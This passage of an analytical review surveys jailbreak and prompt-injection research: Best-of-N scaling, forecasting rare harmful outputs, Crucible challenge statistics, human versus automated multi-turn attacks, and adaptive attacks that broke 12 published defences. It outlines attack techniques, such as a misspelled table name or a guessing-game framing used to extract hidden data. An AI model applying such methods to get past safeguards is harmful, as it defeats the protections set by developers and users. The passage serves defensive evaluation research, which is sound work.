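Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the attempts weren't strictly independent, because Hughes and colleagues had sent them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, but regard this as a minor correction. I think a more serious limitation applies to any reading of b as a property of the model alone. The people who build benchmarks deliberately include requests of varying difficulty, so b may depend partly on their choices.

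### Predicting large attacks from small ones

If the curve is regular, a tester can estimate from a small number of attempts what a more persistent attacker would achieve. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest rates.

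Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, needed only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the number of successes on each request. One of the shape's two parameters, α, then gives the prediction:

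ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should be unbroken after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts. The simpler method is less accurate because it assumes that any request that has failed 100 times will never succeed.

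The best attack can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded on fewer requests than suffixes from a trained attacker model after one attempt, but on more by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In tests on small open models with up to 10,000 attempts per request, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore underestimate the later success rate. Biroli's alternative, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2, while the power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

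Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually switches to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Once nearly all of them have succeeded, the average depends mostly on the hardest one, and the chance that it still hasn't succeeded shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outsider can't do to a closed model, so the exact exponents may not carry over to ordinary text attacks. Still, a rising exponent would help explain why the 2024 predictions were too low for the most vulnerable models.

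### Repeated attempts on newer models

The 2026 studies of Best-of-N mostly use open or older models. Biroli says testing the leading closed models was too expensive and would have broken their terms of service. Hu and colleagues included a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a target when they compared Red-TTT with plain resampling of model-written prompts. The table gives the resampling results, averaged over three kinds of attacker.

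| Target | One attempt | 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 47.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7% | 63.5% |

The figures show that a model can have a serious weakness even when a single attempt rarely succeeds. They don't establish how well the 2024 attack would work now, because these attempts differed much more from one another than random misspellings do.

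For the best-defended closed models, the closest evidence is on prompt injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate after fifteen attempts was 6.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. If every injection had the same chance of working, the formula would give 8.6% and 1.5% from the one-attempt rates. Retrying therefore helped nearly as much as it could have, but the one-attempt rates were very low. Fifteen attempts are too few to predict the success rate after 10,000.

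### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers also have to worry about failures that no single attacker is looking for. A released model may answer billions of queries a day, while a pre-release test may cover a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to predict failures at the scale of release.

They had a model write 100,000 prompts seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the target would give a particular harmful answer, even if it normally refused. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method predicts how high the top probability will be in a larger set. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches, the forecast assumes that:

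−log Q(n) = cn^(−d)

The researchers estimate the constants c and d from the ten riskiest prompts in the small test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The magnitude of the success rate's base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

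Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predicted top probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 72% of cases. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but the forecast is still much more informative than a test that found no failures.

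In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time. The method also worked for behaviour that involves no jailbreak, such as choosing power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions.

The overall risk can be high even when no single prompt works reliably. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets one.

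Forecasts could also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. The researchers used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap attacker model and fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the difference between the two options was large, their choice was right 79% of the time.

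The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which may not hold when attackers adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, much smaller than going from a small test to billions of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on this work by estimating each prompt's risk more efficiently. Its test used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast risk in the other 70%, a much smaller extrapolation.

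### Limits on repeated attempts

A human tester can find a clever new prompt, but can't make enough attempts by hand to establish that a plain request with a few scrambled letters works one time in 2,000. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts for each of 159 requests, or 1.59 million attempts on a single model.

One objection is that real attackers don't get unlimited independent attempts. A provider can limit how quickly an account sends requests and ban it for suspicious patterns, and thousands of garbled copies of one harmful request should be easy to notice. If the provider bans an account after 50 attempts, a request with p = 0.0005 has a 2.5% chance of succeeding before the ban, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. The attempts also stop being independent if early failures lead the provider to tighten its safeguards.

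This objection is strong when a single attacker uses a closed model. It is weaker when the attempts come from many unconnected users, and it doesn't apply to open models, which attackers can run on their own computers. Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need. Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

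Developers can use the same statistics to monitor a released model. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer among the queries the model receives, and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk.

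## Crucible: 214,271 attacks by hand and by program

Crucible is a public website where the security company Dreadnode posts AI hacking challenges. Users choose whether to type their attacks or write a program to send them, and they decide how long to keep trying, unlike in the Best-of-N experiments, where researchers set the number of attempts in advance. In 2025 Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges. Automated efforts solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for efforts by hand. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, the company's 2026 paper on its own automated tool, cites these figures as a reason to automate.

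The challenges mostly test prompt injection, not requests for harmful content. The usual goal is to find a "flag", a secret string that the developer's instructions tell the model to protect. In some challenges the model also controls a database or a command line, and the user has to make it run something forbidden. In others, the user must get the model to output a particular phrase. The site checks submitted flags automatically, so unlike most jailbreak results, these don't depend on a judge's opinion of the model's reply.

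The targets were weak by today's standards, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and open models such as Mixtral and Llama 3. In March 2025 Dreadnode replaced Mixtral with Llama 3.3 70B in many of the challenges, so users working on the same challenge didn't always face the same model.

### What the percentages count

Each percentage is calculated over pairs of one user and one challenge. Someone who tries five challenges and solves three adds five pairs and three successes, regardless of how many queries they sent.

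Dreadnode inferred from the recorded sessions which users had automated their attacks. In automated sessions, requests typically came at regular intervals and varied methodically. Manual sessions had uneven timing, with pauses while the user read the replies. If a user mixed the two approaches on one challenge, Dreadnode counted all of that user's attempts at the challenge as automated. Dreadnode acknowledges that a program that succeeds within a few minutes may look like a person typing.

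| | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of user and challenge | about 6,290 | about 340 |
| Solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average queries per session | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Queries per challenge solved | about 17 | about 680 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the rounded percentages in Dreadnode's table of results for each challenge, and they treat each pair as one session. Based on these figures, Dreadnode appears to have mislabelled one of its main statistics. It says 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but that is almost exactly the share of pairs that were automated. Those roughly 340 pairs could come from far fewer people.

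Only 1.97% of individual queries succeeded. Automated sessions sent about three quarters of all queries, so they dominate that average. A query sent by hand was about 40 times as likely to succeed as one sent by a program. The programs still solved more challenges because they made about 59 times as many attempts, and sending more queries by program takes very little effort.

Purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed ones 63.1%. Dreadnode recommends a mixture, in which people think of promising attacks and programs explore the variations. That is a sensible idea, but these figures neither support nor refute it. The mixed efforts may have done worse because users turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would have put more of the difficult cases in the mixed group.

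### The 614th try and the 12th

Dreadnode describes an automated attack on a challenge called popcorn, in which the model answers questions about a database but has to keep one table hidden. A user's program sent hundreds of prompts, varying the database commands, the comments inside them and the surrounding wording. The 614th worked. It combined a slight misspelling of the table's name with an assurance that the request was safe. The model said it couldn't permit the request, then listed the table's contents.

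Few people would probably keep typing prompts after 613 failures. The successful prompt also doesn't look like one that anyone would have picked in advance.

The other example comes from whatistheflag, in which the model must not reveal a string in its instructions. On the 12th try, a person presented the request as a guessing game that seemed to have a different purpose, and the model gave the string as the answer. Dreadnode argues that an automated system would have had difficulty finding such a creative approach.

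Its own table gives little support for that. Every automated effort on whatistheflag succeeded, compared with 71% of manual ones. The programs may have produced less elegant attacks, but this one wasn't necessary for success. Dreadnode also reports that automation had a 37.1-point advantage even for techniques usually associated with human creativity, such as inventive prompt injections. A person can combine creativity with automation by thinking of an attack and then having a program try many versions of it.

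### Who chose to automate

Dreadnode didn't assign users to work by hand or by program, so the two groups may differ in skill. Writing even a simple attack program takes some coding skill, although Crucible gives everyone starter code. People with that skill may also know more about how language models fail.

An earlier prompt injection contest offers some evidence of this. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), competitors wrote most of the prompts by hand, but some were willing to work hard enough to win that they built tools for sharing prompts within a team and testing them in bulk. If the same kind of person automates on Crucible, part of the 22-point gap is due to differences between the people rather than to automation.

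Differences in commitment may matter even more than differences in skill. A visitor who types three prompts, gets bored and leaves counts as a manual failure, whereas anyone who writes a program has already decided to spend some time on the attack. The average of eight queries suggests that many manual users gave up quickly.

The mix of users makes this more likely. Singapore had the most users, 598, and many of them probably came from a contest that its government technology agency, GovTech, ran with Dreadnode as a supplier. GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (26 Oct 2024)* (2024) advertised a 48-hour opening round and a separate category for pre-university students. The contest attracted more than 1,600 participants, according to GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (11 Oct 2025)* (2025). About 13% of the sessions from Singapore ended in a solution, compared with 25% of those from the United States. A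 large group of beginners working by hand would lower the manual success rate for reasons unrelated to the method.

Contest teams could also have up to four members. If one found a working prompt and shared it, the others could each record a quick solution by hand, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

### Whether hard challenges explain the gap

Dreadnode warns of another selection effect. People have no reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so they are likely to automate more often on the hard ones. That would make automation's overall success rate understate how well it works. Dreadnode worries that the effect could also exaggerate automation's advantage on the hardest challenges, because the people automating those would be the most determined users.

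The table below gives some of the results for individual challenges.

| Challenge | Users | Share who automated | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| popcorn | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| deeptweak | 33 | 48% | 0% | 56% |
| bear4 | 492 | 8% | 84% | 95% |
| whatistheflag | 394 | 5% | 71% | 100% |
| turtle | 87 | 5% | 8% | 75% |
| librarian | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| brig1 | 311 | 5% | 4% | 6% |
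| extractor | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |

Users automated heavily on popcorn and deeptweak, but the other challenges show no clear pattern. Users automated more often on bear4, which 85% of users solved, than on brig1, which 4% solved.

The choice of challenges doesn't explain the overall gap either. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users and kept their own success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. Without popcorn and deeptweak, which nobody solved by hand, the gap narrows but is still 17 points, with success rates of about 71% for automation and 54% by hand.

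Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But many of those results mean very little, because about ten of the challenges had only one or two automated solutions. Turtle's 75% appears to be three successes out of four, and librarian's 25% one out of four. Popcorn is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only about four people tried it by hand. The strongest single case for automation is deeptweak, which requires fine adjustments to a prompt until the output meets set criteria. Nine of about 16 automated efforts solved it, and none of about 17 manual ones did.

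The results for single challenges also don't show how many different people were involved. If a few skilled users automated their attacks on many challenges, their successes aren't independent, and the 69.5% is less certain than it would be with 340 independent trials.

### Solve times that don't agree

Dreadnode reports that successful manual efforts were about five times faster than automated ones, but the medians it gives, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, differ by a factor of nearly eight. There is also a selection effect, because people who succeed by hand within minutes never write a program.

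The times for individual challenges have worse problems. For popcorn, the text gives 82 minutes with automation and 167 by hand, but the table records no manual solutions that could have taken 167 minutes. For whatistheflag4, the text gives medians of 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, while the table gives averages of 321.4 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation. A few very slow solutions could explain that difference, but the text is also inconsistent about which approach is faster on challenges that call for systematic exploration.

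The units are also doubtful, because neither hours nor minutes fits the whole table. The table gives 7,512.7 hours, or about 313 days, for automated solutions to brig1. Dreadnode's list of the models behind each challenge has brig1 starting on 24 September 2024, so a solution that took 313 days would have arrived in August 2025, but the company was already citing the study in June. If the figure is really in minutes, it comes to five days, which is believable. But then the average for whatistheflag4 would be 0.6 minutes, which is impossible if half of those solutions took 25.8 minutes or longer.

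These doubts carry over to a later comparison between people and AI agents. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 70 Crucible challenges on their own and reported that the models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard ones. On turtle, for example, people took an average of 1,296.5 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes. That makes the model about 8,700 times faster, but only about 146 times faster if the human figure is actually in minutes. The elapsed time for people may also include nights, weekends and months when the user had forgotten about the challenge.

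### Persistence and coverage

The Crucible data support the claim that long searches find weaknesses that short ones miss. Automated users made far more attempts and solved more challenges, even after adjustment for which ones they chose, as one would expect from the formula for repeated attempts. The headline comparison can't establish whether a program's attacks are better than a person's. That would require comparing success after the same number of queries, with users of similar skill.

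The case that automation improves coverage is more limited. Programs tried many small variations that people would probably have skipped, and popcorn shows that one of these can work. But the people who wrote the programs chose what to vary. On squeeze3, where the user has to extract a flag too long for the model's output limit, seven people succeeded by hand and neither of the two automated efforts did. Two failures are too few to show that automation is bad at this, but a tester who relied only on those programs would have missed the weakness.

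Models working entirely on their own didn't solve every challenge in 2025 either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 12 models that Dawson and colleagues tested, solved 43 of the 70 challenges. No model solved popcorn, librarian, brig1, brig2 or extractor2, though Crucible users had solved all five. Most models had ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. All 12 models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

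These results don't show how people and programs compare at getting harmful content. A flag is a short string, and a model can reveal it in a single slip, even in the middle of a refusal, as happened in popcorn. Useful instructions for a weapon have to be long and correct, and a model that begins to give them can still stop or get them wrong. Developers also put much more work into blocking dangerous content than Dreadnode put into protecting a practice flag. Dreadnode's 2026 paper tested harmful requests, with a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, but Crucible has no comparable figure for people working by hand.

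## Two trials in which people broke what automated attacks had not

Programs beat people on Crucible, where the targets were practice challenges. People did better than programs in two other trials, which tested defences that automated attacks had mostly failed to break. Scale AI's 2024 trial covered jailbreaks. The other, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but its human contestants attempted only prompt injection.

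### Half an hour with a defended model

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had Scale AI's red-teamers attack four defended versions of the open model Llama 3 8B. Most of these people had already tested at least three leading language models before release. The four defences were:

- RR, also known as circuit breakers, which trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts on harmful content
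- LAT, which trains the model to stay safe while researchers disturb its internal activity
- DERTA, which trains the model to break off and refuse partway through an answer
- Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan that also uses circuit breakers

Red-teamers tested the targets on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, a red-teamer had up to 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window. If the result was only a partial success, a second person tried without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then checked any claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person could try, and another reviewer checked that result.

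For the human attacks, GPT-4o judged last and rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that the reviewers had approved, so the success rates for the human attackers are probably a little low. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged first and flagged 630 replies as harmful, and human reviewers then rejected 166 of them. Both a person and GPT-4o therefore confirmed every success in the results.

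The six automated attacks included GCG, PAIR and the zero-shot method of Perez and colleagues. Two of the six had white-box access, which the people didn't have. In the "combined" column, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
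| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | n/a | 0% (developer's tests) |

On RR, people succeeded on 124 of the 240 requests, while the six automated attacks together succeeded on 20. The Cygnet figures aren't directly comparable because the 0% comes from the developer's own tests, which may have used a different system prompt.

The automated results also didn't show which defence was stronger. RR and LAT did about equally well against the automated attacks, but people got 57 more requests past LAT than past RR.

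Human red-teaming is slow. Successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average. Including failed attempts, people needed about 42 minutes per success, assuming each failure took a full half-hour. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

The defences also made the models less useful. One red-teamer reported that RR could start producing gibberish partway through a harmless answer about what doctors do, because the answer mentioned disease. Another thought all the defended models were too safe to be worth using.

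Li and colleagues also tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. They put 43 biosecurity questions to an "unlearned" Llama 3 8B. People recovered answers to 22 of them (51.2%), while the six automated attacks combined recovered 11 (25.6%). The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity. They found the usual 30 minutes too short, so they worked with no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most of the 240 hours went on failed attempts.

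### Several turns against one

The people in Scale's trial could hold a conversation with the target, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. This makes it hard to tell whether people did better because they were human or because they had several turns. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, and the conversations Scale published average 5.4 messages from the red-teamer.

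People might have broken more than the other 8% with one message, since they had no reason to limit themselves to one. Li and colleagues suggest testing such a limit in a future experiment. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that does hold a conversation, because its code wasn't available at the time.

Unlike the programs, people could also change the target's temperature. They stopped after a set time, whereas the programs stopped after a set number of steps. The programs ran with HarmBench's default settings, so nobody had adapted them to the defences. Li and colleagues say they aren't claiming that human red-teaming is superior.

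The number of attempts may have mattered as much as the number of turns. Best-of-N, which also used single messages, succeeded on 52% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, close to the 51.7% that Scale's red-teamers reached on RR. But it made up to 10,000 attempts per request and counted successes by a looser standard than Scale's reviewers did.

*M2S* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the turns themselves are essential. It condensed Scale's human conversations into single messages, which succeeded more often than the original conversations did. But the originals were at a disadvantage when replayed, because their later messages were written in answer to another model's replies. The condensed messages also came from conversations people had already held, so people may need several turns to find a jailbreak even if they don't need them to use it.

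In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal activations. They trained a classifier on these activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it was more than 99% accurate on single-message examples. They then took harmful answers from successful Crescendo conversations and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. The more it was given, the less harmful the classifier rated the same answer.

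This would explain why a defence trained on single messages often fails to react in a conversation. When the researchers put the whole conversation into a single message, the classifier's results hardly changed. Like *M2S*, this suggests that the accumulated context is what matters, whether it arrives in one message or several. But the researchers examined only five conversations in depth.

### Programs that hold a conversation

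Since Scale's trial, several teams have built automated attackers that use many turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because they ran an automated version of Crescendo against RR. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and uses the model's own replies to move gradually towards the base request. The program made 20 attempts at each of ten requests, with up to ten turns per attempt and up to ten chances to take back a message. It succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks in the defence's original tests.

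The program's 54.2% is a per-attempt rate on ten requests and the people's 51.7% is a per-request rate on 240, so the two aren't directly comparable. The program also had a more lenient judge. A language model alone decided whether it had succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model's verdicts didn't always match their own, so they carried out by hand the five attacks they studied in depth.

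*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among several models. One plans the conversations, another writes the messages, and a third scores each reply. If the score falls, the system rewrites the latest message. On undefended Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 85.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 34.5% for GCG and 18.7% for PAIR. With a larger budget, including up to 50 plans per request, it reached 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

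Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks, but not against Scale's four defences. The training data came from the developers of ActorAttack, an earlier automated attack. ActorAttack succeeded on only 21.4% of requests against this model, while X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%, higher than its rate without the defence. The training had mostly taught the model to resist the kind of attack it had seen. The comparison somewhat favours X-Teaming, because Rahman and colleagues had used the same defended model to choose their settings.

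Scale AI's follow-up, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), also used language models as attackers. According to Scale AI, the two best almost closed the gap with human attackers on GPT-4o, succeeding on 93% and 91% of requests, compared with 98% for people. But against strongly defended models, these attackers did worse than older algorithms that had access to the target's internals.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine target models in ten-turn conversations. Their headline success rate is 97.14%, but it counts a request as broken if any attacker got a fully harmful answer from any target, so each of the 70 requests had 36 chances to succeed. On individual targets, the four attackers' combined success rate ranged from 90% on DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86%, or two requests, on Claude 4 Sonnet.

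In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how much such figures depend on the test. They ran five automated multi-turn attacks on the same 159 requests, first allowing up to 50 messages to the target and using each attack's usual judge. They then counted only successes that three judges agreed on, and then also lowered the limit to ten messages. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

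| Attack | Usual judge | Three judges agree | Three judges, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Most of the lead held by the two attacks that looked best came from lenient judges. Under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming and Crescendo did best on all four target models, though none of the five attacks succeeded on more than about a quarter of the requests to GPT-5. X-Teaming and Crescendo write each message after reading the target's latest reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages beforehand. This suggests that adapting to the target matters, as it did for people. Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of X-Teaming and Crescendo into an attack that beat both on 19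 of 21 models.

Even the same attack on the same model can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues' version of Crescendo broke 67.3% of requests on GPT-4o under their strictest conditions. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Crescendo on the same model with five runs of up to 20 messages each, and it broke at most 12.2%. The second study used a different judge and different HarmBench requests, and its attacker models dated from February 2024, so a weak attacker may explain part of the gap.

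The researchers' own method did better. When a message fails, the program deletes the exchange from the target's conversation but keeps a note for the attacker on why it failed. The method succeeded on 42.2% of the requests to GPT-4o within five runs. With a weaker attacker model, it often did better than the older methods did with a stronger one. Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that most of the gain came from keeping the notes on failures.

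None of these studies repeats Scale's comparison with the same defences, requests and reviewers, so it is unclear how much of the human lead remains. But much of the original gap arose because people could adapt, while the programs were limited to single messages and small budgets.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports the opposite ordering. The defence it tested coped better with Scale's collected human conversations than with X-Teaming. X-Teaming still got harmful answers in about half of its attacks on the strongest version. The paper attributes the difference to X-Teaming's ability to adapt, not to the number of turns. The human jailbreaks were by then a fixed set of attacks that could not adapt to the defence.

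### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this mistake is common in research on defences. Researchers usually test a new defence by replaying known attacks, or by running a standard program such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to break it.

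| Defence | What it does | Protects against | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
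| StruQ | Trains the model on sample attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Prompt injection | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a model forget a secret key | Prompt injection | Above 80% |
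| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against 10 of the 12 defences. The figure for Data Sentinel instead measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. The 95% for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. Without that knowledge, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on the model tested.

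The automated attacks used the same basic loop as earlier ones. In one version, an attacker model made five tries at each target and received the reply and a score after each. Reinforcement learning adjusted the attacker's weights over many such sessions. In another version, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks, which the program kept in a grid similar to Rainbow Teaming's. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand because automated attackers can learn to exploit the scoring function.

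Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in a day. A defence that makes attacks expensive could still be worth having, since real attackers have limited budgets, but the prompt injection attacks weren't especially demanding. Successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries.

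Against circuit breakers, reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests, while the red-teamers in Scale's trial had managed 51.7% on RR, the same type of defence. The program did this by revising a single text, without a long conversation. It had advantages that the red-teamers lacked, including a description of the defence and access to the model's output probabilities. Still, the result shows that earlier automated attacks on circuit breakers failed more because of the methods researchers had tried than because of any general limit on programs.

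### What a static test hides

For prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues also compared their search with a static attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks such as managing email and calendars. The table gives success rates for some of the defences with two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
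|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A researcher who added a defence and replayed the attack would therefore get a perfect result even if the defence did nothing.

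On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON each cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero, but the adaptive attack still worked most of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often gives way more easily than most once somebody designs a new attack for it.

The adaptive results vary more than the paper's headline suggests. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues say defences based on prompting give no extra protection, but on this model Spotlighting reduced the search's success from 75% to 47%. The evidence for that benefit is weak because they used only 80 combinations of tasks and results varied a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

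Some of the protection also made the agent less useful. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. An agent that does about half as much work gives attackers fewer chances.

Nasr and colleagues say researchers should have already learned the lesson of these results from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers published defences for image classifiers and others broke them with variations on known attacks. A simple program could break those defences far better than any person. People have often done better than programs at attacking language models, so they say a convincing test needs both people and programs.

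### More than 500 people and one search

The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with a harmful action that the participant had to make the agent carry out. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know which model it was or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, and the shortest on each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to continue after their first success.

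Participants beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues then compared them with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded on 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one participant succeeded on each of the 29. OpenAI's GPT-Red later outperformed people on prompt injection.

The 100% is consistent with the success rates for individual submissions, which were mostly low. Half of the 30 combinations of model and defence had a rate below 3%. By the formula for repeated attempts, even a 3% rate gives about a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent submissions, and hundreds of participants could each submit repeatedly.

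Other contests show the same pattern. In spring 2025, a contest run by Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that people on the platform broke 100% of the agents, with one violation every 25 chats.

The percentage of successful submissions also depends heavily on who takes part and what they submit. In 17 of the 30 combinations in Nasr and colleagues' contest, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. With the PromptGuard filter, for instance, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably did not help attackers. People may have developed an attack on the undefended version and then reused it against the defended one. Beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly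 also lower the success rate without making a skilled attacker any less dangerous.

Comparing 100% with 69% therefore doesn't establish that a person is a better attacker than a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues add that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so even these comparisons are rough.

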